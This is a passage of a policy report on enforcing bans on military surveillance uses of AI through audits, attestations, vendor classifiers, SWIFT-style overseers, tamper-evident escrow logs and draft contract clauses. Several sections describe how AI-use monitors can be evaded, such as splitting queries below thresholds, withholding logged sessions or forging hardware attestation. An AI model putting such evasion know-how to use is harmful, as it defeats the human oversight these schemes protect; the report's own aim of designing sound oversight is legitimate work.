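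The United States lifted the ban in 1988 after Israel gave assurances that it would not use the weapons against civilians, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bomb Sales to Israel OKd*. After Israel's 2006 war in Lebanon, the State Department told Congress that Israel had probably violated its agreements again. The precise terms were still classified, DefenceTalk reported, so even after the earlier suspension, outsiders could not check what Israel's promise meant.

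### What an AI contract can borrow

Safeguards inspectors can respond to eight missing kilograms of plutonium without deciding whether a state has a weapons programme. An AI contract could similarly list measurable events that start an inquiry, such as a search through the location records of more than 1,000 people in the United States. The Denver query would probably cross that threshold, and the vendor would not have to prove that it was "surveillance" to get an inspection. A buyer could split a large search into small ones, much as a state could divert plutonium a little at a time. The threshold should therefore apply to the total number of people whose records are searched over a month, across all of the buyer's accounts.

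A government that would refuse an ordinary check, as Italy did with Paragon, might accept managed access, which would let it cover the names of sources and operations while an inspector with a security clearance saw the instruction given to the model and the type of data it searched. An information barrier could reveal even less, with software counting the searches and reporting only whether they crossed the threshold. The software could not decide whether a search was "deliberate" unless the parties first agreed on how to measure that.

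The Iran deal offers a way to start an inspection without the accused party's consent. An AI contract could set a deadline for the parties to agree on access and, if they don't, send the dispute to a small panel on which the buyer has a vote but not a veto. If the contract provides for automatic suspension, it should name who may trigger it, including after a merger or a change of supplier, and keep the monitoring in place during the suspension. American officials have been reluctant to make findings that would end all sales to a buyer, which is another reason to prefer a partial suspension.

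### Where the comparison fails

Nuclear work leaves physical evidence. Inspectors can wipe a surface with a cloth and find particles of uranium or plutonium years later, even if the operator has destroyed the records. A query to an AI model may leave only a log entry, and whoever controls the system can delete the log or stop keeping one. Diverting plutonium also leaves less in the original stock, but a buyer can copy a file of location data or the model itself and leave the original intact.

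A vendor that runs the model on its own servers could compare the amount of text the model processed with the amount recorded in the logs, as a partial substitute for material accounting. An unexplained gap would suggest missing records without revealing what anyone asked. If the model ran on the buyer's own computers, the buyer would control both numbers unless special hardware protected them.

AI misuse can also happen too quickly for inspectors to stop it. A state needs days or longer to turn stolen plutonium into weapon components, so an inspector has some chance of catching the theft in time. A model can return the names and addresses of demonstrators within seconds, so an inspection can only deter the next search or lead to the deletion of the results.

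A company also lacks the powers that help states enforce these agreements. Russia accepted American inspectors partly because it could send its own to American bases, and both countries could watch each other by satellite. A vendor has no comparable access to offer the Pentagon in return. The United States struggles to check how foreign governments use the weapons it supplies, even though it can refuse to supply them. An AI vendor has less leverage, because the government it has to check on can exclude it from the market.

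A vendor may therefore do better to give the inspection right to an official body that can already enter classified facilities. The Pentagon's inspector general is one candidate, although the secretary of defense can block that office's investigations. The contract could treat such a block as a refusal to cooperate and let the vendor suspend the disputed activity until an inspection occurs.

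## Compliance attestations and audit rights in cloud computing

Federal agencies cannot check every outside computer system that holds their data, so they rely heavily on attestations, which are signed statements by a company or an outside assessor that the company meets stated requirements. The main schemes are FedRAMP for cloud services sold to agencies, SOC 2 for cloud services generally, and the Pentagon's CMMC for defence contractors. All three make the vendor accountable to the buyer, whereas a ban on certain uses of AI needs the buyer to be accountable to the vendor or the public. The record of these schemes suggests which checks would work for such a ban.

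### Who assesses the vendor and who pays

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), established in 2011, lets agencies reuse one another's security reviews. An outside assessor tests a provider's safeguards, scans its systems for known weaknesses and tries to break in. An agency then decides whether to accept the remaining risks. The assessor repeats some of the tests each year, and between assessments the agency depends mostly on the provider's own reports.

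The provider hires the assessor. According to FedRAMP's 2012 guidance, agencies typically required the provider to pay as well, and relied on an international standard for inspection bodies to keep the assessor independent.

A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on a company's controls. The company pays the firm, chooses which systems the report covers and writes the description of them. In a Type 1 report, the firm assesses only whether the controls were suitably designed on one date. In a Type 2 report, it also assesses whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. If a company promises to cancel departing employees' access within a day, a Type 1 auditor reads the procedure, while a Type 2 auditor might pick 25 departures and check when each person's access ended. A Type 1 report on a usage prohibition would show only that the buyer had a policy against the forbidden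 uses.

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) covers companies that handle sensitive but unclassified defence information. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) describes three levels. Companies with the least sensitive information check themselves every year against 15 requirements. Those with more sensitive information must meet 110 requirements and, depending on the information, either assess themselves or hire an accredited assessor every three years. Companies with the most critical information must meet 24 more, and Pentagon staff assess them. Companies at every level also affirm each year that they still comply.

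| Scheme | Who pays the assessor | What the assessor tests | What the company only declares | What can follow a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP | Usually the provider | All safeguards at first, then some each year | Its description of the system, and most changes between assessments | Loss of authorisation, or a fraud suit by the government |
| SOC 2 | The company | The design of controls, plus a sample of records in Type 2 | The scope and the description of the system | A contract or fraud claim by a customer |
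| CMMC, self-assessed | Nobody | Nothing | Everything | A fraud suit by the government |
| CMMC, assessed from outside | The contractor, or the Pentagon at the top level | Every requirement, every three years | Compliance in the years between | Loss of certification, or a fraud suit by the government |

The Pentagon planned to expand outside assessments in November 2026, but suspended that phase in July. According to the Department of War's *About CMMC*, the department will rely on self-assessments and selected government assessments during a review of the scheme. The law firm Troutman (2026) reports that the Pentagon blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" and a severe shortage of assessors. The Small Business Administration estimated that compliance could cost a small firm about $593,800 per outside certification. The Pentagon's estimates covered only the assessments and ranged from $4,042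 to $117,768.

The Pentagon received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments on CMMC reform, and over half supported the pause, according to Harper's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (2026). The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, told a cybersecurity conference that compliance is only "a point-in-time check". By late October, the reform task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

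### What happened when someone checked

Government auditors have found problems with both the assessments and the agencies that use them. In 2019, GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* found that many agencies still used cloud services that FedRAMP had not authorised. Of the four agencies GAO examined closely, three had security assessment reports that only partly summarised test results, and none had complete plans for fixing weaknesses. In a later audit, cloud providers told GAO that outside assessors were inconsistent, though providers have their own reasons to criticise the firms that assess them.

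The Pentagon inspector general's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* (2025) covered 11 CMMC assessment firms. The accreditation body had authorised all 11 without adequately verifying that they had both a certified assessor and a certified quality-control lead, and the Pentagon had no process for catching such lapses. The audit shows a weakness in the scheme, but it did not test whether the firms' assessments were wrong.

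Self-assessment has a worse record. Defence contractors score themselves on a scale from −203 to 110, losing points for each requirement they have not met. LOGZONE, a Navy contractor, gave itself 110 in October 2021. Government assessors scored it at −170 in February 2024, according to the law firm Sidley (2026). Another contractor, MORSE Corp, claimed 104 when its true score was −142, according to DTC Inc.'s *Your SPRS Score Is a First Impression* (2026). Both cases became known through fraud settlements, so they don't show how inaccurate the average self-score is.

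Wider audits suggest that the problem is common. DoD OIG's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) reviewed five audits covering a total of 29 contractors. Contracting officials had consistently failed to set up ways to verify compliance, and in three of the audits, contractors did not produce and review reports of activity on their systems. Pentagon assessors similarly reported that three of the ten requirements contractors most often failed to meet concerned logs (Henderson and Spence, *Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC)*, 2022). An auditor would need these reports and logs to check compliance with a usage prohibition.

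The Cyber AB (2026), the nonprofit that accredits CMMC assessors, calls self-assessment "a failed methodology". It has an obvious interest in outside assessment, but it also criticised its own self-assessments as less rigorous than the outside ones that followed, partly because its technical staff were reporting on their own work to their bosses. An agency's programme office would face the same conflict when reporting on its own use of a model.

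In a 2026 survey that MeriTalk reported, 96% of contractors said their self-assessed score would survive a review, but only 60% had a current score on file. At least 36% were therefore confident without having a current score on file.

### The penalty for a false statement to the government

The False Claims Act makes anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for government money liable for three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim, which was at most $27,018 in 2023. Private citizens can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the recovery, which gives employees a reason to report their own company. The Justice Department maintains that a company can be liable even without a cyberattack, according to Hogan Lovells.

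Recent settlements over cybersecurity statements vary widely in size. Swiss Automation, a machining company, paid about $420,000 in a case that Lollar describes. LOGZONE paid $507,144 and MORSE paid $4.6 million. Honeywell Aerospace paid $2,042,518 in September 2026, according to Shumaker's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement*. Mayer Brown (2026) reports that a defence contractor and the company that had bought its cybersecurity business paid $8.4 million after a whistleblower's complaint.

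These payments may be too small to make false statements unprofitable. LOGZONE's settlement was lower than the Small Business Administration's estimate of what outside certification can cost a small firm. A company that expected a similar settlement, and only a small chance of getting caught, would save money by signing a false statement. But legal fees, the risk of losing future contracts, and the risk that an employee will sue all add to the cost of a false statement.

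### What Microsoft left out of its security plan

In July 2025 ProPublica revealed that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems. American "digital escorts" with security clearances supervised the engineers but often lacked the technical skill to judge their work. The arrangement had lasted about a decade and, according to ProPublica, escaped the notice of Pentagon officials under three administrations.

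Microsoft said it had disclosed the practice to the government. But the copy of its Pentagon security plan that ProPublica obtained did not mention operations in China or foreign engineers, so checking each statement in the plan would not have revealed the arrangement. ProPublica reported that Microsoft had also used escorts in a cloud service for civilian agencies.

Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for this work, and the Pentagon ordered an audit. In September 2025 the Pentagon banned the practice for all its cloud vendors and required them to keep a digital record of maintenance by foreign engineers, according to ProPublica. A record of what people did is much harder to get around than a plan for what they should do, provided someone qualified reads the record.

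### An attestation signed by the buyer

A buyer's attestation is a statement the agency signs about how it has used the model, much as an arms importer signs an end-use certificate. The form should ask about facts, because an agency asked only whether it had conducted domestic surveillance might define surveillance narrowly and answer "no."

| Part of the attestation | What the agency would state |
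|---|---|
| Named official | Who signed, what authority they have over the programme, and which records they checked |
| Covered systems | Every contract, account, reseller order and installed copy through which the agency uses the model |
| Categories of use | How many sessions fell into each category, such as searches of purchased location data |
| Exceptions | Each use that may fall within a prohibition, its claimed legal basis, and any legal opinion that narrows the contract's terms |

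In the Denver example, the planner's search would appear in the count for location data even if the agency denied that the search was surveillance. Some details in an attestation would be classified, so a cleared representative might read the full version while the vendor received only the totals. The list of covered systems should be complete, because an omission can defeat a review, as Microsoft's plan showed. A named official also has a personal reason to ask questions before signing.

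The False Claims Act would not punish an agency for a false attestation. The Act protects the government's money, and an agency that lies to its vendor is not claiming payment from the government. The government would also be paying any damages to itself. The vendor could not easily sue for deceit either, because the Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows some suits over wrongs by federal employees, excludes misrepresentation. An official who knowingly lied might be committing a crime, but the Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute.

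The contract has to supply the missing penalty. It could make a false attestation a breach with agreed damages, and protect employees who report one. It could also include a term modelled on CMMC, under which a company's certification lapses if it fails to affirm its compliance each year. Under that term, an agency would lose access for a sensitive programme if nobody signed the attestation. The vendor could enforce this without proving misuse.

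### Terms of an audit right

An attestation is much more reliable if the official who signs it expects someone to check it. Government buyers often have a right to examine a contractor's records, but vendors have no default right to examine the buyer's. Tillipman argued that the government also fails to secure adequate audit rights and transparency when it buys AI commercially. An agreement could therefore leave each side unable to check the other.

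A standard defence procurement clause in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) requires contractors to give government cybersecurity assessors access to the facilities, systems and personnel they need, and gives contractors 14 business days to answer the findings. A usage audit could put the same duties on the agency. DIBCAC (2020), the Pentagon's assessment centre, distinguishes self-assessment, document review and "over-the-shoulder" validation. For a usage prohibition, over-the-shoulder validation would mean watching an official retrieve the sampled sessions from the live system, so that the agency could not prepare an edited set.

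The audit should cover every system in the attestation and allow the auditor to look for systems missing from it. The agency could still mask sensitive details under managed access, as in chemical weapons inspections. But the auditor should see the sessions themselves, because a summary written by the agency would reflect the agency's interpretation.

Audits could occur about four times a year on dates the agency cannot predict, and also after a credible allegation. Five working days' notice might be enough for a sample of logs. The duty to preserve records should begin when the contract does, since in the 4DD case an agency's contractors deleted copies during the count. The contract could include a presumption that records missing without a good explanation show forbidden use. Otherwise the agency might benefit from its own poor records, as the Navy did against Bitmanagement.

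The auditors need security clearances, which the government controls. Since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), courts have rarely reviewed clearance denials. The parties should therefore agree on several cleared auditors before deployment, and the agency should have to replace any auditor it later excludes. If the agency rejected all of them or missed the deadline for access, that would count as refusing the audit, and the vendor could suspend the disputed activity.

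Neither party should choose the auditor for a particular audit or be able to withhold the auditor's fee. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested such an arrangement on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. They assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported pollution more truthfully than auditors the factories chose and paid, and the factories they audited then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the source of payment alone mattered.

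Cleared inspection already happens on a large scale. According to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026), the agency that inspects contractors with access to classified information conducted more than 4,600 security reviews in fiscal 2025. It spent over $160 million on this mission, or roughly $35,000 per review, although the money also paid for other work. A usage audit might cost more because the auditor would have to interpret what people did, but that would still be small compared with a $200 million agreement.

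### What a sample of 3,000 sessions can show

Suppose an agency has a million sessions with a model in a year, and 1 in 1,000 is forbidden. An auditor picks 3,000 at random. Each has a 99.9% chance of being permitted, so the chance that the sample contains at least one forbidden session is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

On average the sample would contain three forbidden sessions. The calculation assumes that the auditor draws from a complete list and recognises every forbidden session. If the auditor recognises only half of them, the effective rate falls to 1 in 2,000 and the chance of finding at least one falls to about 78%. The agency can cause the same fall by withholding half of the forbidden sessions or labelling them as something the audit does not cover, such as "logistics".

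| Forbidden sessions left in the list | Forbidden sessions the auditor recognises | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| All | All | 95% |
| All | Half | 78% |
| Half | All | 78% |
| Half | Half | 53% |
| One in ten | All | 26% |
| None | All | 0% |

A larger sample can make up for an auditor who misses some forbidden sessions. An auditor who recognises half of them needs to sample about 6,000 sessions to get back to a 95% chance of finding at least one. But no sample is large enough if the agency withholds every forbidden session, so someone other than the agency should hold the full list of sessions.

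The auditor can also test the list by planting sessions that look forbidden. If the agency hides half of such sessions and cannot tell which are tests, the chance that all ten planted sessions appear on the list is about 1 in 1,000.

Even an honest audit that finds nothing can miss a lot of misuse. With a sample of 3,000 sessions, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 sessions were forbidden. In a year with a million sessions, up to about 1,000 forbidden ones could have gone undetected. One of those could be a search covering everyone at a demonstration, so a low rate of forbidden sessions does not mean little harm occurred.

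An auditor can find violations with less work by sampling the riskiest sessions more heavily. Suppose all 1,000 forbidden sessions are among 20,000 that used data about people in the United States. One in 20 sessions in that group is forbidden, so a random sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. At ten minutes per session, the auditor would need 10 hours instead of 500. The auditor would still need a smaller random sample of everything else, to discourage the agency from labelling risky sessions as routine.

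Auditors may also flag permitted sessions by mistake. If they do so 1% of the time, a sample of 3,000 sessions with three real violations will also produce about 30 false alarms. A second reviewer should therefore examine each flagged session, along with the agency's explanation, before the vendor suspends anything.

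## Monitoring by the vendor or by a third party

A sampling audit depends on a complete list of sessions that the agency cannot edit. A vendor that runs the model on its own servers can keep such a list, and it can also screen each request before the model answers. OpenAI says it has this kind of control over its Pentagon deployment. If a vendor lacks that control, a third party has to hold the records.

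### OpenAI's safety stack as enforcement

OpenAI claims it can verify that its red lines are not crossed, largely through classifiers that it runs and updates in the cloud. A classifier is usually a smaller model that reads a request or an answer and estimates how likely it is to fall into a forbidden category. The system can then block the request, or let it through and flag it for human review. OpenAI also promised not to supply models with their "guardrails off".

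OpenAI argues that the cloud-only rule keeps its models out of fully autonomous weapons, because such weapons would need to run the model on board. That is true of a drone that has lost its radio link, but a model in the cloud could still help choose targets before launch.

A filter lets the vendor interpret the ban first, because a blocked official has to ask the vendor to change the filter. Writing in Washington Technology, Tillipman found this ironic because the Pentagon had objected to a private company constraining the military, yet seemed to have given OpenAI significant control over how the system works in practice.

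OpenAI's control depends on which contract term prevails when a filter blocks a lawful request, a question Tillipman found unsettled. If the permission for "all lawful purposes" prevails, the department can demand that OpenAI remove the filter, and the safety stack enforces little beyond existing law. If OpenAI's "full discretion" over the safety stack prevails, the company has something close to the veto that Hegseth refused to give Anthropic. OpenAI could leave the filter on while the two sides argued, but Altman may not have expected to win the argument. He told employees in early March that Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon used the contract, according to CNBC reporting cited in The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*.

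The same article questions how OpenAI's cleared experts could oversee a department with more than two million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian staff. Under the February 27 contract amendment that The Intercept obtained, OpenAI engineers embedded with the military help officials install and use the system, and may work in combatant commands. These engineers would be watching for misuse by the people they are there to help. OpenAI's announcement did not explain who reads the classifiers' results or whether those results can leave a classified network.

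### What the contract records add

The February 27 amendment, released in September 2026, has a section called "System Oversight" that could have answered these questions, but the government redacted all of it. The section might let OpenAI monitor the department, or it might only describe how the department supervises its own use of AI. The Google and xAI documents released so far have no such section. Those companies may still have oversight rights under their classified-network agreements, which The Intercept was still waiting to receive.

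A contract version labelled P00003 caused more argument. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, it called for "OpenAI Mission Models" built for national security work with "minimal refusal rates". Both sides recorded their agreement to a version with the same label in a separate document dated February 6.

OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that the phrase is in the final contract. OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed it in a draft and removed it after the company rejected it. The Intercept had asked for final documents only, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Days later the lawyer said it was not the final version and promised to send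 the "correct document", without giving a date. There was no public sign of that document by early December.

The denials may well be true, since agencies do release the wrong papers. But the February 27 amendment has a section with the same heading as the disputed one, and the government redacted that section's text, so outsiders cannot check the denials. The records show that the department wanted a model that rarely refused.

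A model that rarely refuses can still be monitored. Refusals come mostly from a model's training, but a separate classifier can record requests that the model answers. A department that cannot accept refusals during an operation might accept having its requests recorded and reviewed later. For a surveillance ban, these records may matter more than refusals, because the text of a request often doesn't show whether the use is forbidden.

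### What a classifier can tell from a query

In the Denver example, a classifier could recognise location data and detect that the planner wanted to know where demonstrators spent the night, but the ban may depend on several questions that the classifier could not resolve.

| Question | What the session shows | What an inspector would also need |
|---|---|---|
| What did the user ask for? | The request and the answer | Usually nothing |
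| Where did the data come from? | The format, and perhaps a label | The purchase record or court order |
| Are these people in the United States? | Coordinates, if the model sees them | Usually nothing |
| Why did the user want it? | Any purpose the user stated | The order or plan behind the request |
| What happened next? | Later requests in the same session | Messages, reports and interviews |

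Classifiers work best when the text itself is dangerous, as with instructions for making nerve gas, which look much the same whoever asks for them. In 2025 Anthropic researchers reported that classifiers aimed mainly at chemical weapons and similar dangers raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. A request to search location records, however, could be identical whether the purpose is illegal surveillance or a court-approved search for a kidnapper.

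Even a good classifier produces many false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose an agency has a million sessions a year and 1,000 are forbidden. A classifier that catches 90% of the forbidden sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the others will produce 900 correct flags and 9,990 false ones. Only about 8% of the flagged sessions would be violations. If the classifier wrongly flagged only 0.1%, the figure would rise to about 47%. The vendor could not treat a flag as proof of a breach in either case, so someone with access to the facts has to examine each flagged session.

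### How outsiders watch the Treasury search bank data

The best precedent for that kind of examination comes from counter-terrorism. SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative, carries payment messages between banks around the world. After the September 11 attacks, the US Treasury began ordering SWIFT to hand over messages stored in the United States. SWIFT kept copies of all its messages there until the end of 2009, when it began keeping European data in Europe. The Treasury then needed Europe's agreement to get that data. The European Parliament rejected an initial deal but approved a revised one, which took effect in August 2010.

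The European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022) describes how a search works:

1. The Treasury sends a request for certain types of message from certain regions, normally once a month. Europol, the EU's police agency, checks that the request is as narrow as possible, and SWIFT must then supply the data.
2. The Treasury keeps the data on a system with no connection to any other database. An analyst cannot run a search without entering the evidence that links its subject to terrorism. The system automatically aborts searches that could return more than 10,000 leads.
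3. Independent overseers, some retained by SWIFT and one appointed by the Commission, can see every search and its justification, either live or in the logs. They have American security clearances. They can demand more information and block any search.
4. The Treasury may not pass on any results until the overseers have finished their review.
5. The system deletes data that no search has extracted after five years.

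The overseers checked every search within one working day, and most of them as they happened. The figures for December 2018 to November 2021 show how often they stepped in:

| | Number | Share of searches |
|---|---|---|
| Searches by Treasury analysts | 29,807 | 100% |
| Questioned by the overseers | 697 | 2.3% |
| Stopped as the analyst ran them | 22 | 0.07% |
| Blocked later, from the logs | 92 | 0.31% |

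Most of the 697 questions were routine. About half of the 114 stopped or blocked searches used terms that were too broad or contained errors, such as a misspelled name or two swapped digits in an account number. The other half concerned subjects too far removed from terrorism. The Treasury could suspend an analyst's access until the overseers were satisfied.

The overseers caught about four-fifths of these searches only after they had run. They could still stop the Treasury from using the results, but the analyst may already have seen them. Reviewing AI use after the fact would have the same weakness.

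The arrangement undermines the claim that secret work rules out independent oversight. For more than a decade, outsiders have read the reasons for counter-terrorism searches, and the Treasury still considers the programme effective. Europe had bargaining power because the data was on its territory. A vendor that runs its model on its own servers has a similar advantage until it hands the model over.

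### Weaknesses in the SWIFT arrangement

A block rate of 0.38% could mean that analysts behave well because they know someone reads every search, or that the overseers are lenient. The European review team chose 20 searches at random and found no violations, but at 95% confidence that result rules out only a violation rate above about 14%. The Treasury withheld some details of the sample as classified and read the report before publication to identify anything too sensitive to publish. The European Commission said it was "overall satisfied" with the safeguards.

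Europol's check on the data requests looks weaker. It handled 33 requests in the period, taking about two days on each, and has never found that one broke the rules. Almost half of the leads from the searches go to Europol, so it benefits from the data collection it is supposed to limit. The overseers seem to have been stricter with European governments' own requests for searches. The Treasury reported that 44 of 508 such requests did not go ahead during the period because they needed more evidence of a link to terrorism.

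The overseers also cannot see what happens outside the system they watch. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the NSA was getting SWIFT data by another route. The European Parliament called for suspending the agreement, but the Commission accepted American assurances and kept the agreement in place. The Treasury says it cannot track how investigators later use the leads it shares. A vendor or third party monitoring an AI model would similarly miss the use of a second, unmonitored model and anything an analyst did with a printed answer.

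Monitoring doesn't always prevent mistakes either. In September 2020 the Treasury told SWIFT's auditors that it still had a batch of raw messages from 2015 it should have deleted. Staff had accidentally saved the batch while copying data to new storage, and auditors had witnessed the copying.

The biggest obstacle to using this model for AI is volume. Treasury analysts ran about 828 searches a month, each for a single purpose. An agency with a million AI sessions a year would have about 100 times as many, on every subject from payroll to targeting. Human overseers could read only the small share that software selected for them.

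### The technical parts of an escrow

In escrowed monitoring, a third party holds the records and opens them only under agreed conditions. Most of the tools already exist, though some are much more mature than others.

The best established is the tamper-evident log. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and even a small change to the text produces a different code. Each new code in the log also depends on the one before it:

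new code = hash(previous code + new entry)

If someone alters entry 500, every later code changes, so an outsider who has kept a copy of the latest code can detect the change without reading the entries. Public logs of website security certificates have used a related method since 2013, and major browsers now require it. But the method cannot detect an answer that was never logged, so the system should release the model's answer only after the log has accepted its entry.

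Splitting a key among several people is also well understood. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to hide a key as the point where a line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. Each holder gets a different point on the line. Any two holders can combine their points to find the line and recover the key, but one point alone reveals nothing about it. The problems that arise are usually human ones. In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to rerun its election because it needed all three key holders to decrypt the result and one had lost his key. It then changed the requirement to two of the three.

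Usage summaries reveal patterns without showing individual conversations. Anthropic's Clio, published in December 2024, uses a model to describe conversations, groups similar ones and discards groups that are too small. In 2025, Google researchers proposed a version called Urania, which adds a mathematical limit on how much the summary can reveal about any one conversation. Summaries could show a vendor that an agency's use of location data had tripled, but they are poor at finding one planner's query because the rules that protect privacy remove rare cases.

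Hardware attestation lets a chip sign a statement identifying the software it has loaded, so an outsider can check that the agreed classifier and logger are running. Nvidia sells AI chips with this feature, and Apple uses attestation in its cloud AI service. In October 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract the signing keys from current Intel and AMD processors and forge such statements. The vendor most needs attestation on computers in the buyer's own building, but it is least reliable there because the buyer has physical access to them.

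Zero-knowledge proofs can show that a statement is true without revealing the information that proves it, but they remain slow for large models. In 2024, researchers needed up to 15 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed one input correctly. A 2025 system, zkGPT, took less than 25 seconds, but for GPT-2, a far smaller model from 2019. An escrow could require a much simpler proof, such as one showing that the month's total of searched records stayed below a limit. Existing methods can handle this because it only involves arithmetic on numbers already in the log.

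TOPLOC, a method published in 2025, is a cheaper way to check which model gave an answer. It stores a small fingerprint of the model's internal calculations so that an inspector can later repeat them and compare. In its developers' tests, it detected every change of model or prompt without a false alarm. Because the inspector has to see the prompt, the method suits an investigation better than constant monitoring.

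### One query, from logging to opening

Suppose the Denver planner's command has accepted an escrow. The agency, a cleared representative of the vendor and an independent inspector each hold one share of the key. Any two shares open a record, so the vendor cannot read one alone and the agency cannot stop the other two from opening one. The inquiry starts if the command searches the location records of more than 1,000 people in the United States in a month.

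1. The planner enters a purpose, "force protection", and a data source, "commercial purchase". As at the Treasury, the system will not run the query without them.
2. The system encrypts the request, the answer and the planner's entries under a key used for this record alone. It adds the record to the log and sends the latest code to the escrow holder, who learns nothing from it about the content.
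3. A classifier on attested hardware labels the query as a search of location data in the United States and counts 1,400 phones.
4. The monthly total passes 1,000. The escrow holder receives the record's number and the name of the limit, but no text.
5. The inspector notifies the agency, which has a few days to explain. It might produce a court order, for example.
6. If the explanation isn't enough, the inspector and the vendor's representative combine their shares in a secure room. They open this one record, and only the inspector reads it.
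7. The inspector checks the record against the stored code and asks for the purchase contract, the planner's orders and an account of who received the list.
8. The vendor learns only whether the use complied, whether it broke the ban, or whether the agency refused to cooperate.

The log cannot settle step 7 because it does not contain the planner's orders or show where the list went. The outcome therefore depends on the agency's answers or its refusal to answer.

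### Secrecy, delay and the log as a target

The log would be classified at least as highly as its most secret entry. It could be more sensitive than any single entry, since thousands of routine questions may together reveal a planned operation. The escrow holder therefore needs an approved facility and cleared staff, and the government controls both. Alternatively, the agency could keep the log on its own network and send only the codes outside. It could still destroy the log, but it could not hide having done so. A monitor that the vendor cannot read or control would also be easier to defend in court, now that judges have accepted a vendor's influence over its model as a possible security risk.

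Delay matters less if the escrow only keeps records. The SWIFT overseers held up at most 2.3% of searches, and financial investigators can usually wait a day, but a commander under fire cannot. The parties could require live approval only for planned searches of Americans' data, with an emergency exception that triggers a review the next day. They also need a plan for when the monitors are unavailable. During the pandemic, a flood drove the SWIFT overseers out of their workspace, and the Treasury found them another within 24 business hours.

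The log would attract spies. In 2024, Chinese government hackers broke into American phone companies and copied information that law enforcement had requested under court orders. In *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), Harold Abelson and 14 other security experts warned that systems built to give governments special access to encrypted messages create concentrated targets and add complexity, which tends to produce new flaws. Their warning also applies to an escrow, although here the special access is to the government's records.

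The cyberattacks on US agencies during the review period did not harm the Treasury's isolated system, but an AI log is harder to isolate because it has to take in entries from everywhere the agency uses the model. Using a separate key for each record and deleting records early if no inquiry needs them limits how much a thief can read. The log could also omit the most harmful part of the answer, which in the Denver case is the list of places where demonstrators sleep. A full copy in escrow would expose the same people the ban was meant to protect. The log could instead keep the request and a code for the answer, and the inspector could repeat the search if necessary. To make that possible, the agency would have to keep the data until the time for an inquiry had passed.

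## A surveillance ban drafted to survive a hostile reading

The draft clauses below would stop a military agency from using an AI model to analyse bulk data about people in the United States. They are an illustration, not legal advice. They assume an Other Transaction agreement, because standard procurement terms restrict a vendor's right to suspend service.

### Most published models bind the seller

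The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) give a public buyer the system's logs, a yearly audit and the right to publish the audit's conclusions. A supplier that misses the deadline for fixing a defect is automatically in default. The buyer describes the system's "Intended Purpose" in an annex, but no clause forbids the buyer from using the system for other purposes. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026) also puts the enforceable duties on the manufacturer, such as accepting a new legal review when a weapon's software changes.

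*The urban right to AI* (2026) comes closer to limiting the buyer. It proposes that city contracts give independent reviewers access to logs and models, and name an office that can pause or end a system's use, though a city could still choose one of its own offices.

The closest model is *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, which a former Google DeepMind researcher wrote for an AI company to adopt. It bans "untargeted profiling", which it defines by the data and the output, not by intent. Seven reviewers, most of them company staff, would check sensitive contracts within ten working days, but the company's leaders could overrule them. The main sanction is that AI staff would receive a yearly report on how often leaders did so. The Framework would therefore constrain the company's leaders more than the government.

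### The ban and its exceptions

> 1. The Agency shall not use the System to analyse bulk data about people in the United States if the output singles out individual people or devices. "Bulk data" means records about more than 1,000 people. The source of the records and the purpose of the analysis make no difference.

The ban does not use the words "intentionally" or "surveillance", so an agency cannot escape it by redefining them. It also sets a number, whereas the Framework covers data about "a substantial number of persons", which a hostile lawyer could take to mean millions.

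A buyer's lawyer would reply that the agency can cut a file into slices of 999 phones, and that nobody knows whose phones they are. Both arguments could work, so the clause needs two more sentences:

> The Agency shall add together all records that the System examines for it through any account in any 30-day period. A device counts as a person, and a device located in the United States counts as a person located in the United States.

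The lawyer could also object that the ban now covers the agency's own payroll and the search for a known kidnapper. That is true, so the draft needs exceptions.

> 2. The ban does not cover (a) a search about a person named in a court order; (b) the Agency's records about its own staff; (c) statistics about groups of at least 50 people; or (d) a search needed to prevent imminent death or serious injury.

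Under American law, a company can be a "person", and the secret orders for bulk phone records named phone companies. The first exception should therefore cover only "an individual whom a judge has named as the subject of the search, on facts specific to that individual".

"Imminent" is also risky. In a paper that leaked in 2013, the Justice Department argued that a terrorist leader could pose an imminent threat without clear evidence of a specific attack in the immediate future. The draft can require the specifics:

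> Before an emergency search, a named official shall record the act the Agency expects, and its place and time. The Agency shall send this record to the Decider within 24 hours.

The Framework is stricter here, because it requires a judge's approval for individual analysis of anyone in the United States, with no national security exception. But it exempts "overt, publicly acknowledged" analysis for non-intelligence purposes. A command could announce a programme to protect its troops and claim that exemption for the Denver query.

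### Later laws and conflicting permissions

> 3. References to law mean the law in force on December 1, 2026. Later law may narrow the exceptions but not widen them.

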